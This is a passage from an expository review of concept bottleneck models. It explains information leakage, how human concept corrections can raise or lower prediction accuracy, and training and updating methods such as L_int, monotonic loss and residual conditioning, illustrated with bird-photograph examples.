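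Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that embedding models trained with RandInt responded much better to corrections than those trained without it. Raising RandInt's intervention probability slightly reduced accuracy on uncorrected photographs, and the benefit levelled off at around 0.25.

RandInt did not carry over to the other designs. In a plain bottleneck, a true value replaces the score, so the encoder learns nothing about that concept from the label error in that step. The effect resembles dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network so that it depends less on any one of them. When the concepts are incomplete, this can push f to rely less on each concept, the opposite of what a designer would want. RandInt made the standard bottlenecks worse on the faces and slightly better on the birds, and the hybrid model still trailed the embedding model after both had trained with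 it.

### Accurate concepts do not make a bottleneck

The hybrid model predicted its concepts well and still barely responded to corrections. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace such problems to the training objective, even in models with no residual channel. Call R_j the part of the representation that belongs to concept C_j, and X the photograph. Training makes R_j predict C_j, which means a high I(R_j; C_j). This is the mutual information, or how much knowing one of the two reduces uncertainty about the other. A real bottleneck would also need

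I(R_j; X | C_j) = 0,

so that once the concept is known, R_j reveals nothing more about the photograph. Ordinary training does not ask for this. If R_j contained a complete copy of the photograph, it would predict the concept perfectly and be no bottleneck at all.

The researchers withheld a property from the concept list to measure how much extra information about it the model's representation carries. They trained one classifier to predict the property from the true concepts and another from the true concepts plus the representation. The measure is the drop in uncertainty from the first classifier to the second, as a share of the property's total entropy.

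In images of a robot arm, the withheld property was horizontal position, which helped with the task. A plain bottleneck's representation accounted for 28.1% of the uncertainty about horizontal position, compared with 35.0% for a network with no concept training and 43.2% for an embedding model. For vertical position, which was irrelevant to the task, the figures were 7.4%, 11.3% and 15.5%, respectively. The concept models predicted every concept in these images with 100% accuracy, so concept accuracy did not reveal the leftover information.

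The effect was much smaller on the birds, at 3.8% for the plain bottleneck and the ordinary network and 3.9% for the embedding model. Presumably the listed attributes largely identify the species, which leaves little uncertainty about the others. The robot-arm result shows that perfect concepts and heavy leakage can coexist, but not that leakage is heavy in every dataset.

This makes it harder to choose which number to write in. If R_j contains only the wing colour, there is a natural value for "black". But if it also contains horizontal position, the right value for a black wing differs between photographs, and a fixed percentile overwrites the position along with the colour. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting many concepts in a plain bottleneck could even increase its error, and Verghese and colleagues study this kind of harm directly.

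Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a loss that pulls each R_j towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. To correct a concept, the user sets R_j to the matching value. With a weak or moderate version of this loss, corrections worked better than in the other models tested, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected. Corrections worked almost equally well in all the models on an animal dataset where none leaked much. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit from a related penalty, with accuracy rising steadily as more groups of concepts were set to their true values.

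When the concepts are incomplete, the extra loss necessarily lowers accuracy without corrections. At its strongest, it cut accuracy on the robot-arm task from 99.9% to 24.9%, and on the bird task from 77.6% to 73.5%. Almudévar and colleagues suggest recovering some of this accuracy by adding one more component for the missing information. The result would be a hybrid bottleneck with cleaner concept scores, but it would still need something to stop the new component from copying the concepts, because the loss on R_j doesn't limit what other components contain.

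### Measuring leakage in embedding models

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose two scores for excess information. The concepts-task leakage score measures how much more a learned concept ĉ_i reveals about the label y than the true concept c_i does:

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y)).

Dividing by the label's entropy H(y) keeps the score between 0 and 1. A negative difference counts as zero because it means the model learned the concept badly, not that information leaked.

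The interconcept leakage score compares pairs of concepts. It asks how much more two learned concepts reveal about each other than the two true concepts do:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i) H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j) / √(H(c_i) H(c_j))).

Black wings and black tails are correlated, so some shared information is legitimate, and subtracting the second term accounts for it. In both cases, the researchers average over concepts to score a whole model.

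Two plain bottlenecks show why such scores are useful. Both classified simple 3D shapes and got every concept and label right. They differed only in λ, the weight on the concept error, which was 0.1 in one model and 0.01 in the other. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with the true values, the model with λ = 0.1 lost nothing, but the model with λ = 0.01 ended up 67 points below a predictor trained on the true concepts. The second model's scores had already been on the correct side of 0.5, so the replacement only rounded them to 0 or 1, which removed the decimals its predictor had been relying on.

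The leakage scores were higher for the second model and, as they should be, close to zero for bottlenecks that pass on only a yes or a no. Across eight datasets, the concepts-task score correlated at between 0.49 and 0.84 with the accuracy that plain bottlenecks lost under full correction. The interconcept score correlated with that loss at between 0.41 and 0.86.

The measure has to be modified for embedding models. Errors in mutual information estimates depend on the number of dimensions, so subtracting the estimate for a single yes-or-no label from the estimate for a 16-number vector would not mean much. Parisini and colleagues therefore leave out the subtraction and compare embedding models with one another. Label accuracy was higher in models whose mixed vectors carried more information about the label, and it was not correlated with concept accuracy. They conclude that embedding models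 owe their accuracy largely to leakage. The measurement is consistent with the purpose of the design, which gives each concept a vector to let more information through.

The interconcept result is less expected. Putting more weight on concept accuracy generally reduced leakage in plain bottlenecks. In embedding models, the same change reduced leakage in the probabilities p but increased the information each concept's vector contained about the other concepts. A user who inspected only the probabilities would think the model leaked less. Without the subtraction, part of the increase could reflect real correlations, because a vector that better represents black wings also better predicts black tails. But if the rest is leakage, correcting one concept changes its p and leaves the old value in the vectors of every other concept, as in the XOR example.

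Parisini and colleagues also found a form of leakage that comes from training with corrections. For any photograph, one of a concept's two vectors matches the truth: c⁺ if the concept is present and c⁻ if it is absent. A correct intervention always uses the matching vector, so training with RandInt can reduce the label error by putting more label information in that vector than in the other. They call this alignment leakage and measure it as the difference in label information between matching and non-matching vectors. It appeared on the bird dataset and on one synthetic task, where it grew with RandInt's probability and the weight on concept accuracy, but not on three other datasets.

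This offers a second explanation for the embedding model's good results. When the birdwatcher sets "black wing" to true, the species prediction may improve because f now receives the correct wing color. It may also improve because the correction selected a vector that already carried information about the species. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggested that the model tolerates a few wrong values because the non-matching vectors also carry useful information about the label. Alignment leakage is compatible with this, since it requires only that the matching vectors carry more.

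Parisini and colleagues therefore treat a bad response to corrections as proof of leakage in a plain bottleneck, but do not treat a good response as proof that there is none. Some of their embedding models leaked heavily and still lost no accuracy under full correction. That may be good enough for a birdwatcher who only wants the right species. If she wants to know how much a black wing counts towards "cormorant", she cannot work it out from the improvement, because that also includes the effect of whatever else was in c⁺.

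## When a correct concept makes the prediction worse

A correct concept value can make the prediction worse, as it did on a small scale in the knee X-ray control model of Koh and colleagues. A hybrid model can go wrong in more ways, because nobody corrects its residual numbers.

Verghese and colleagues call this intervention harm. Let S be the set of concepts that someone corrects. R_S is the expected task loss when the concepts in S have their true values, the other concepts keep their predicted values, and the residual channel z keeps its old value. The harm is

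η(S) = R_S − R_∅,

where R_∅ is the loss with no corrections. A positive η(S) means that the corrections made predictions worse on average. Some individual photographs may still have improved.

A full correction sets every labelled concept to its true value, and a partial correction sets only some of them. The birdwatcher will nearly always make partial corrections, since she is unlikely to go through 112 attributes for one photograph. A partial correction can make the prediction worse even when a full correction would not, and even if the model has no residual channel. Suppose such a model estimates a bird's length by adding its body length and its tail length. The encoder puts the boundary between the two in the wrong place, so it predicts 32 cm for a 30 cm body and 13 cm for a 15 cm tail. The total, 45 cm, is right. If she corrects only the body, the total drops to 43 cm, and it returns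 to 45 cm when she also corrects the tail.

### A residual that records the encoder's mistakes

The next example is also made up, and is simpler than any in the papers discussed here. The concept c is whether the bird's wing is black, and the label is equal to c. Half of the 100 photographs show black-winged birds. The encoder misreads the wing in ten photographs taken against the light, five with black wings and five with pale ones. The residual number z is 1 for those ten and 0 for the rest. The label predictor f outputs the exclusive-or of the predicted concept and z, so it repeats the predicted concept when z = 0 and reverses it when z = 1.

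| Photographs | True concept | Predicted concept | z | Answer before correction | Answer after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | black | black | 0 | black | black |
| 45 | pale | pale | 0 | pale | pale |
| 5 | black | pale | 1 | black | pale |
| 5 | pale | black | 1 | pale | black |

The model starts with 100 right answers, and correcting the concept for the ten misread photographs makes those ten answers wrong. If the loss is the share of wrong answers, the harm is 0.10. The number z indicated that the encoder had misread the wing. The misreading no longer matters once the birdwatcher supplies the right colour, but f still reverses that colour.

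Correcting a concept can also make a linear model's prediction worse. Suppose the encoder gives a black wing a score of 0.6 instead of 1, z contains the missing 0.4, and f adds the score and z to get 1. If we correct the score to 1 but hold z at 0.4, f gives 1.4.

### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *Position*, the conference version of the defence of leakage cited earlier, that removing all leakage is the wrong goal. A leak-free bottleneck with an incomplete concept list loses accuracy, and people rarely accept a large loss in return for interpretability. A practical model therefore has to leak something, and designers should control what it leaks instead of stripping everything out of z that isn't needed or having no z.

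Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. Both assume that each concept's representation splits into a part C̄_i, which a correction overwrites, and a remainder R_i, which it does not. In a hybrid model these correspond to the concept score and the residual channel. The first condition is sufficiency:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

The right side measures how much the photograph X reveals about the label Y to someone who already knows the true concepts, and the left side measures the same for the remainder. Sufficiency therefore requires the remainder to contain everything about the label that the concept list missed.

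The second condition is localisation:

I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i),

where Ĉ_−i stands for the representations of all the other concepts. The part that a correction overwrites has to add as much information about the label, given the rest of the bottleneck, as the true concept adds given the other true concepts. A residual channel with an exact copy of the wing score would fail this test. Given the copy, the score itself would add nothing, so the left side would be zero.

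The black-wing model passes both tests. The concept determines the label, so once we know it, neither the photograph nor z adds information, and both sides of the first condition are zero. In the second condition, the true concept supplies exactly 1 bit about the label because half the wings are black. Knowing z alone leaves both labels equally likely, because the misread photographs are evenly split between black and pale wings. Once z is known, the predicted concept determines the label, so it also supplies 1 bit.

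The equality is exact only when the encoder's errors are independent of the concept, as they are with the even split. If all ten misread birds had black wings, z = 1 alone would determine the label, and the left side would fall to about 0.89 bits, which is still close to 1.

So a model can satisfy both conditions exactly, with a complete concept list, and still lose ten points of accuracy when given correct information. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that the conditions describe only the representation, while the response to a correction also depends on f, so this result doesn't refute the paper. Ordinary hybrid models may meet the conditions and still respond badly. The paper treats benign leakage as necessary for a model that is both accurate and correctable, and adds a training loss to make f respond well to corrections.

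### Training on fully corrected concepts

The extra loss, L_int, is the ordinary label loss computed after replacing every concept with its true value:

L_int = E[ L_y( f(g(x | C := c)), y ) ].

Here g(x | C := c) is the bottleneck after full correction, which in a hybrid model is the list [c, z]. Training adds L_int to the usual loss with a weight λ_int. The added term requires one more pass through f per step, and it lengthened training of one concept embedding model by about 10%.

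L_int favours sufficiency for a simple reason. With cross-entropy as the loss, and an f flexible enough to match the true probabilities, the best achievable value is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so the encoder can lower the loss only by increasing the second term, which is the information about the label that the remainder adds to the true concepts.

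Espinosa Zarlenga has no such proof for localisation, but offers a hypothesis based on the fact that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. During L_int training, f receives the true wing colour in a known place. The simplest solution is to read it there and use the remaining numbers for whatever the concepts lack, because a network that also stored the wing colour in z would have to learn it twice.

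One experiment supports this. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network on the 22-attribute bird dataset without a concept loss, so nothing directly rewarded any neuron for matching an attribute. Training with L_int overwrote 22 chosen neurons with the true attribute values. After training, the network responded to corrections, and its neurons partly tracked their attributes. Given one photograph with an attribute and one without, the matching neuron gave a higher value to the photograph with the attribute about 81% of the time on average.

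On the 22-attribute birds, hybrid models with 500 unlabelled numbers and embedding models trained without RandInt gained nothing from corrections. Adding L_int made both respond strongly to corrections as well. With all 112 attributes, both gained from corrections even without L_int, though less than a bottleneck with little leakage, so leakage was not the whole problem on the shorter list.

The hybrid model's results are the most surprising because it had so much room to bypass the concepts. Before any correction, it identified 73.31% of species, compared with 47.61% for a plain bottleneck whose f had learned from true concepts. Its concept predictions were almost as good as the plain bottleneck's. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the plain bottleneck was with all 22 attributes correct. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' RandInt training had not made hybrid models this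 responsive to corrections, although Espinosa Zarlenga regards it as an indirect way of minimising L_int.

The paper also checked whether the hybrid model used the concepts the same way as the plain bottleneck. For each species, it compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five matched, about the same as the 4.45 for two plain bottlenecks trained from different random starting points. Without L_int, only 2.01 matched. This is good evidence that L_int moves weight from the unlabelled numbers to the concept scores, though a large weight on "black wing" doesn't establish that the score reflects only wing colour.

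Training with L_int cannot fix a design in which correcting a concept erases useful leakage. On an animal dataset with only nine concepts, plain bottlenecks trained with L_int started out more accurate than bottlenecks that leaked little, but lost accuracy as corrections replaced their scores. Hybrid and embedding models avoid this because corrections leave their unlabelled information intact.

### How much harm the two conditions allow

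Verghese and colleagues prove that sufficiency and localisation place no limit on the harm. The black-wing model already suggests this. If its label is multiplied by b, so that the answer is either 0 or b, the harm in squared error becomes 0.1b², which grows without limit as b increases. Their Theorem 1 proves a similar result for an incomplete concept list, where leakage is supposed to be useful.

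The construction needs one labelled concept C and one unlabelled factor U. Say that C is "black wing" and U is "webbed feet", each present in half the photographs and independent of the other. The label is a number,

Y = C + bU, with b greater than 1.

The encoder misreads the wing with a small probability p, whatever the values of C and U. Call its reading Ĉ. The residual number is Z = Ĉ ⊕ U, where ⊕ is exclusive-or, so Z is 1 when the predicted wing value and the true feet value differ. To recover the feet, f combines Z with the wing score, and its answer is

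f(Ĉ, Z) = Ĉ + b(Ĉ ⊕ Z).

Before any correction, Ĉ ⊕ Z equals U, so f always gets the feet right. When the encoder gets the wing wrong, the answer is off by 1, so the expected squared error is p.

After the correction, f computes C ⊕ Z. In a misread photograph, C is the opposite of Ĉ, so the result is the opposite of U. The wing term is now right but the feet term is wrong, so the answer is off by b. The expected squared error is b²p. With p = 0.01 and b = 10, it rises from 0.01 to 1. The same 1% of photographs have wrong answers before and after the correction, but the error in each grows from 1 to 10.

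Localisation holds exactly here, for much the same reason as in the black-wing model. Sufficiency nearly holds, because someone who knows the true wing colour can work out the feet from Z unless the encoder misread the wing. The missing information is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, which is 0.08 bits out of 1 for p = 0.01. Making p smaller shrinks this gap, and making b larger can keep the harm arbitrarily large.

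The theorem concerns the two conditions, not L_int, which would penalise the large corrected loss in this example. Training could fix the problem by storing U itself in z, so that f became Ĉ + bz. Correcting the wing would then remove the error of 1 without affecting the feet. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks entangle their residuals with their concept scores in this way, and whether L_int separates them.

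### The monotonic loss

L_int tests only the state in which every concept is right. With 50 concepts there are 2^50 possible sets of corrections, and a user could stop at any of them. Verghese and colleagues therefore ask for monotonicity, meaning that correcting one more concept should never increase the expected loss, whichever concepts the user has already corrected. If this holds at every step, no set of corrections can make the expected loss higher than it would be with no corrections.

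Their monotonic loss penalises the steps that break this rule. For one photograph, let ℓ_S be the label loss after correcting the concepts in S. The penalty for then correcting concept i is

max(0, ℓ_{S∪{i}} − ℓ_S).

Suppose the loss rises from 0.50 to 0.62 after the first correction and falls to 0.40 after the second and last. L_int includes only the final 0.40. The monotonic loss adds a penalty of 0.12 for the first step and nothing for the second.

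Training cannot cover every correction step, so five are sampled per batch of photographs. Each sample sets how many concepts are already correct, then which ones, then which to correct next. The monotonic loss can change the residual channel and f but not the predicted concepts. Otherwise the model could avoid the penalty by making its uncorrected concept scores worse, so that every correction looked like an improvement.

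### How often corrections did harm

The researchers first used artificial data adapted from *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026). Every concept in the data is a number drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and the input is a noisy linear mixture of five labelled concepts and between 2 and 15 unlabelled ones. The yes-or-no label depends on whether a weighted sum of all the concepts, plus noise, is above zero. A parameter ω, between 0.1 and 0.9, sets how much the unlabelled concepts count in that sum. The hybrid models had five residual numbers and used linear encoders and label predictors.

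The researchers tested all 32 sets of corrections to the five labelled concepts, and all 120 orders of making them, on 10,500 models. When training used neither extra loss, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state, and full correction was also harmful on average. Adding L_int made full correction beneficial, but some partial corrections still did harm. Adding the monotonic loss as well cut the worst harm from partial correction by up to 99.7%. Used alone, the monotonic loss reduced the harm from full correction less than L_int did.

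More weight on the unlabelled concepts was associated with more harm from full correction and a larger share of harmful correction orders, but not with a larger worst harm from partial correction. At moderate settings, the two losses changed label accuracy by at most 0.043 percentage points.

The second study used the bird photographs. The researchers drew up 80 lists of 50 attributes, chosen to vary in how well they identified the species. For each list, they trained three hybrid models with 32 residual numbers: a baseline with neither loss, one with L_int, and one with both losses. They tested every model on the same 512 random orders of correction, because 50 attributes have too many possible orders to test them all.

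In the baseline models, correcting all 50 attributes raised the average loss by 0.0198. With L_int, full correction lowered it by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the correction orders passed through at least one harmful state before full correction. Adding the monotonic loss reduced that share to 51.4% and the average worst harm from partial correction from 0.0054 to 0.0004.

The percentages overstate the harm because the study counted an order as harmful if the average loss at any intermediate point exceeded the uncorrected loss by more than one hundred-millionth. The loss is cross-entropy, so a rise of 0.0198 means that the model's typical probability for the right species fell by about 2%. Rises of 0.0054 and 0.0004 mean falls of about 0.5% and 0.04%. With both losses, about half the orders still did some harm, but the worst of it was tiny on average.

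The benefit of correction was also tiny. A birdwatcher who supplied all 50 true attributes to an L_int model would improve its typical probability for the right species by about 0.2%. The hybrid model in Espinosa Zarlenga's bird experiment gained much more from corrections, probably in part because that experiment gave L_int five times as much weight relative to the label loss. Another likely reason is that it used the version of the data in which every bird of a species has the same attributes, so a "true" attribute could give f information about the species that was not visible in the photograph. Verghese and colleagues used attributes recorded separately for each photograph, which is closer to what a birdwatcher could provide from a picture.

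The extra losses did not lower accuracy on the species labels, which was 77.94% for the baseline, 78.21% for the L_int models, and 78.11% for the models with both losses. Concept predictions got worse, with mean squared error rising from 0.1410 in the baseline to 0.1558 with L_int. Adding the monotonic loss lowered it only to 0.1461.

Harm tended to be greater when attribute lists were less complete, as in the artificial data, but the relationship was modest. For each standard deviation increase in incompleteness, harm from full correction was 0.13 standard deviations higher and the number of harmful orders was 0.19 standard deviations higher. None of the 80 lists was close to complete. By the study's measure, even the best left about 60% of the uncertainty about the species unresolved.

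The study also corrected attributes in random order. A birdwatcher would start with obvious mistakes or with whatever she could see clearly, and the researchers note that the harm could differ if people chose the order.

### Unfamiliar pairs and familiar pairs with new meanings

Verghese and colleagues attribute much of the harm to pairs of concept values and z that were absent from f's training data. As in the earlier disc example, changing the concepts while holding z fixed can produce a combination that no photograph would produce. When the concept list is incomplete, f has to rely more on z, so a mismatch can do more harm. Correcting only some of the concepts also adds mismatches among the concepts themselves, as when someone corrects the wing colour but not the tail colour, although the two are nearly always the same.

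Debot and Marra likewise say that how well a model responds depends partly on whether corrected states stay within the training distribution. The explanation also fits the success of the monotonic loss, which exposes f to many mixtures of true and predicted concepts. But the explanation remains an inference, because the experiments measured harm and did not measure how unusual the corrected pairs were.

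It also cannot explain the case in Theorem 1, where each of the four possible pairs of wing score and residual number occurs in a quarter of the photographs both before and after the correction. The correction changes what a pair means. Before the correction, a bird with a wing score of 1 and Z = 1 never had webbed feet. In a photograph where the correction changes the score from 0 to 1, a bird with that same pair has webbed feet.

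The black-wing model has the same property. Five unedited photographs give the pair "black, z = 1", and in all five the wing is actually pale. After the correction, five others give that pair, and their wings are black. A test that only looked for unusual activations would find nothing wrong with either model. Retraining f alone could not make its predictions right both before and after correction, since f would have to give two different answers to the same input. Training has to change the encoder, or f needs an input that marks which concepts someone has corrected.

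Another remedy is to make f depend less on z. Debot and Marra measure this dependence by replacing each photograph's residual values with values drawn from the whole training set and counting how often the answer stays the same. They then add a training penalty for differences between the predictions made with the original values and those made with the replacements. Models trained with the penalty responded better to corrections. On a celebrity-photograph task, much of the weight in a linear hybrid model also shifted from the residual channel to the concepts, while accuracy fell from 84.94% to 84.75%.

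Corrections can still do harm when a model scores fairly high on this measure. The black-wing model would score 90%, because z changes the answer in only ten of its 100 photographs, but a correction makes the prediction wrong in all ten. Raising the score to 100% would make f ignore z. Corrections would then be safe, but uncorrected accuracy would fall to 90% unless the encoder learned to recognize wings against the light.

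All these remedies retrain the model to work with an old value of z. The black-wing model would need no retraining if correcting the wing also set z to 0. Marcou and colleagues use a rule that changes the residual after a correction, and they train their model with a version of L_int that uses the changed value.

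## Updating the residual channel after a concept is corrected

Resetting z to 0 works in the black-wing model because we know what z stands for. Nobody knows what the residual stands for in a trained network, so researchers have tried basing the rule for changing it on the statistical dependence between the concepts and the residual, the smallest change that makes an activation consistent with the correction, or the model's uncertainty about the photograph.

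### Conditioning on the corrected concept

The statistical approach started in models with no residual channel. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a yellow warbler whose "yellow primary colour" score is wrong. Yellow warblers are yellow all over, so correcting that score also gives good reason to expect a yellow crown. An ordinary bottleneck leaves the crown score unchanged, so a user has to correct it separately.

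A stochastic bottleneck predicts a multivariate Gaussian distribution for each photograph instead of a single list of scores. The encoder outputs a mean logit for every concept and a covariance matrix, which describes how the logits vary together. The model draws 100 samples from this distribution, turns each logit into a yes or a no, and averages the resulting label predictions. If someone corrects concept i, the mean logit of another concept j moves by

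(Σ_ji / Σ_ii)(z_i′ − μ_i),

where μ_i is the old mean for concept i, z_i′ is its corrected logit, Σ_ii is its variance and Σ_ji is its covariance with concept j. The crown score therefore moves a lot if the two logits covary strongly, or if the encoder was badly wrong about the primary colour.

On bird images, small everyday images and artificial data, correcting concepts raised accuracy faster in these models than in the alternatives, especially over the first few corrections. An older design that predicts the concepts one after another matched or beat them only when nearly every concept was correct, and it took 15 times as long to run. The comparison slightly disadvantaged embedding models, which had to be trained without RandInt.

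The corrected logit in the formula is usually set by Koh and colleagues' percentile rule, which uses the 95th percentile of the concept's training logits for a yes and the 5th for a no. Vandenhirtz and colleagues point out that this can shift the predictions for other concepts in the wrong direction. Suppose the 95th percentile for "black wing" is a logit of 3, and the encoder predicts 4 for this photograph. When the birdwatcher confirms that the wing is black, the rule lowers the logit from 4 to 3, and every concept that usually goes with black wings becomes less likely, even though she agreed with the model.

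This isn't necessarily rare. If 10% of the photographs show a concept and the encoder ranks them all above the others, half of them lie above the 95th percentile. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead search a region of logits that are plausible under the Gaussian. They choose the point that makes the true values most likely, and allow only shifts towards those values. This worked better than the percentile rule on the birds.

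### Adding the residual to the Gaussian

Vandenhirtz and colleagues suggested a side channel as future work, and Marcou and colleagues later built one. Their residual stochastic bottleneck puts the concept logits z_c and the residual logits z_r in one joint Gaussian. The means are μ_c and μ_r. The covariance matrix contains a block Σ_cc for the concepts, a block Σ_rr for the residual and a block Σ_rc that links the two. After someone corrects every concept, the residual logits have the new mean

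μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c′ − μ_c),

and their covariance shrinks to Σ_rr − Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ Σ_cr, where Σ_cr is Σ_rc transposed. The label predictor f then receives the true concepts together with residual values drawn from this updated distribution.

Suppose a model has one concept, "black wing", and one residual number. The encoder gives the concept's logit a mean of −2 and a variance of 4, and the residual's logit a mean of −1 and a variance of 2. Their covariance is 2. The birdwatcher says that the wing is black, and the percentile rule turns this into a logit of 3, which is 5 above the concept's mean. The ratio of the covariance to the concept's variance is 2/4, so the residual's mean logit rises by 2.5, from −1 to 1.5, and the variance of its logit falls from 2 to 1. At these mean logits, the probability that the residual is 1 rises from 27% to 82%.

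Marcou and colleagues tested this on the birds and animals with shortened concept lists, using 20 residual numbers. Before any correction, the accuracies were as follows:

| Model | Birds, 22 attributes | Animals, 9 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 64.77% | 92.50% |
| Stochastic bottleneck | 49.03% | 68.43% |
| Embedding model | 64.77% | 91.87% |
| Residual stochastic bottleneck without L_int | 64.43% | 91.87% |
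| Residual stochastic bottleneck with L_int | 68.20% | 91.77% |

The residual recovers information that the short concept lists leave out. Adding L_int, the label loss after full correction, raises accuracy by nearly four points on the birds but doesn't improve it on the animals. With all 22 bird attributes corrected, the model with L_int passed 90%, while a linear classifier gets 84.91% from the true attributes alone, so f must still be getting useful information from the residual. The embedding model was slightly more accurate once all the attributes were corrected, but the residual model was more accurate after only a few corrections, which is all a birdwatcher would usually make.

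On the animal data, the first few corrections slightly worsened the concept scores before later ones improved them. The same happened with the stochastic bottleneck without a residual on the full list of 85 animal attributes. This may be partly because both models used the percentile rule in these experiments, but Marcou and colleagues did not test the alternative.

The researchers also stress-tested the residual's size. With 20 residual numbers, the bird model responded to corrections even without L_int. With 500 and no L_int, accuracy stayed almost flat however many attributes they corrected. The concept scores still improved about as much as in the other versions, so the corrections reached the bottleneck but f made little use of them. Adding L_int restored a strong response and made the curves for 20 and 500 residual numbers similar.

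All the versions in this test conditioned the residual on the corrections, including the one that barely responded, so conditioning isn't enough to make a model correctable. It may not be necessary either, because Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid models held the residual fixed and still responded strongly after training with L_int. Those models also had 500 unlabelled numbers and used the same 22 bird attributes. The two studies trained their models differently, so their accuracies don't show which treatment of the residual is better, but L_int made a large difference in both.

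### What the covariance can miss

Conditioning treats a correction as evidence about the input. If a birdwatcher looks at a photograph and reports a black wing, it makes sense to revise the model's other estimates for that photograph. But conditioning is the wrong method if she wants to know what the model would predict for a larger bird that was otherwise the same, because it also changes whatever is merely correlated with size.

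Even as a way of handling evidence, updating the residual depends on having the right covariance. The 0.75 rule in the cormorant example used one slope for every photograph, so it raised z for a blackbird in a garden. Marcou and colleagues' encoder outputs a separate covariance matrix for each photograph, which could avoid this mistake. If glare washes out a wing, the wing score becomes uncertain, and so does any residual number that depends on the same feathers. The two would tend to be wrong together, so their covariance should be large. In the garden photograph, there is plainly no sea, so the residual number has little variance. This limits its covariance with the concept score, and correcting the score would hardly move it.

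It is hard to know whether the trained matrix works like this. For pairs of concepts, the training labels show directly which errors occur together, but the residual has no labels, so the concept loss gives no direct evidence about Σ_rc. Training shapes Σ_rc mainly through the label loss, a penalty that discourages dependencies, and L_int if the designer includes it. Σ_rc is perhaps better understood as an update rule that was useful in training than as a measurement of how wings and backgrounds vary together. L_int also tests the rule only when every concept is correct, so a partial correction may move the residual in a way that was never tested during training.

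A concept and a residual number can also be strongly related without conditioning having any effect. Across a set of photographs, their covariance is

Cov(z_c, z_r) = E[Σ_cr(x)] + Cov(μ_c(x), μ_r(x)).

The first term is the average covariance within a photograph, and the second is the covariance of the means across photographs. The update uses only the covariance within the photograph being corrected. Suppose the residual mean is an exact copy of the wing score's mean, but the random variation around the two means is independent. The residual and the wing score are then closely correlated across the dataset, but Σ_rc is zero for each photograph, so the copy keeps its old value after a correction. The same kind of copy made corrections fail in ordinary hybrid models.

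Marcou and colleagues concede that weak covariance within a photograph limits the update. They plot the learned matrix for two animal photographs. Different residual numbers depend on different concepts, and the pattern differs between the two photographs. The plots show some dependence that the update can use, but not how far typical corrections move the residual or how much moving it improves accuracy.

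Conditioning also fails on the black-wing model, for a different reason. Its z equals 1 when the encoder misread the wing, which happens for 10% of black-winged birds and 10% of pale ones, so z is independent of the true colour. It is also independent of the predicted colour. Learning that a wing is black therefore gives no reason to change z, and because the covariance is zero, the formula leaves z unchanged. The right update is to set z to 0 whenever a person supplies the colour. A Gaussian fitted to the concept and z cannot express that, because the update depends on whether the colour was supplied by a person, not on which colour it is. Training with L_int might stop a network from learning such a residual, but the conditioning update would not repair one that already existed.

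### The smallest edit that satisfies a probe

*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* starts from an ordinary network with no bottleneck. Its researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads concepts from the network's internal vector h, using a modest set of labelled examples. To correct a concept, they search for a new vector h′ that minimises

λ L_c(q(h′), c′) + d(h, h′).

Here q is the probe, c′ is the list of desired concept values, L_c measures how far the probe's output is from c′, and d is the distance from the original vector. A larger λ puts more weight on matching c′. The rest of the network then runs on h′. In one illustration, the network misclassifies a grizzly bear as an otter, and editing a few concepts such as "fierce" and "timid" changes the prediction to "grizzly bear".

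The method assumes that the nearest vector with the right reading is a good substitute for the one the network should have had. Which numbers the edit changes depends heavily on the probe. In the cormorant model, c is 0.2, z is 0.3 and the output is 0.4c + 0.6z. If the probe reads only c and the birdwatcher asks for a reading of 1, the smallest edit raises c to 1 and leaves z at 0.3, so the output is 0.58, the same as when z is held fixed. If the probe instead reads the average of c and z, the smallest edit adds 0.75 to both, giving 0.95 and 1.05, and the output is 1.01. The model answers "cormorant" with one probe and not with the other, yet both probes could look accurate if c and z usually agree in the training photographs.

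With a linear probe and Euclidean distance, which the main experiments use, the best edit doesn't change the part of h that is perpendicular to all of the probe's directions. Changing that part would increase the distance without affecting any of the probe's readings. If the network stores a second copy of the wing colour there, that copy keeps its old value.

The list c′ also contains the probe's old readings for concepts that nobody corrected. When someone changes the warbler's primary colour to yellow, the search is therefore set up to keep the yellow-crown reading as it was, whereas a stochastic bottleneck would raise it. If the crown really is yellow and the network missed it, the search preserves that mistake. For a question about primary colour alone, though, keeping the crown reading fixed is closer to what the person asked.

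Without retraining, these edits improved predictions on the artificial, bird and animal datasets. They did not help on chest X-rays, where the network predicted whether a scan showed any abnormality and the concepts were 13 findings such as fractures and fluid in the lungs. The researchers suggest that the network may not have relied much on those findings. They also warn that edits are likely to be spurious when the probe predicts the concepts poorly.

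The X-ray network did respond to corrections after the layers that follow the edit were retrained on edited vectors in which a random half of the concepts had their true values. It then gained more from corrections than a concept bottleneck did. Its AUROC without any corrections also rose slightly, from 0.789 before retraining to 0.808 after. AUROC is the chance that the network ranks a random abnormal scan above a random normal one.

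Larger values of λ made corrections more effective but moved h further from the vectors the network normally produces. On the artificial data, most edited vectors stayed among the ordinary ones at λ = 0.2, but many fell outside them at 0.4, and the experiments used 0.8 by default. Some of the improvement may therefore come from states the network would never reach by itself. This is acceptable if the aim is a better diagnosis, but it weakens any claim about how the network normally uses a finding.

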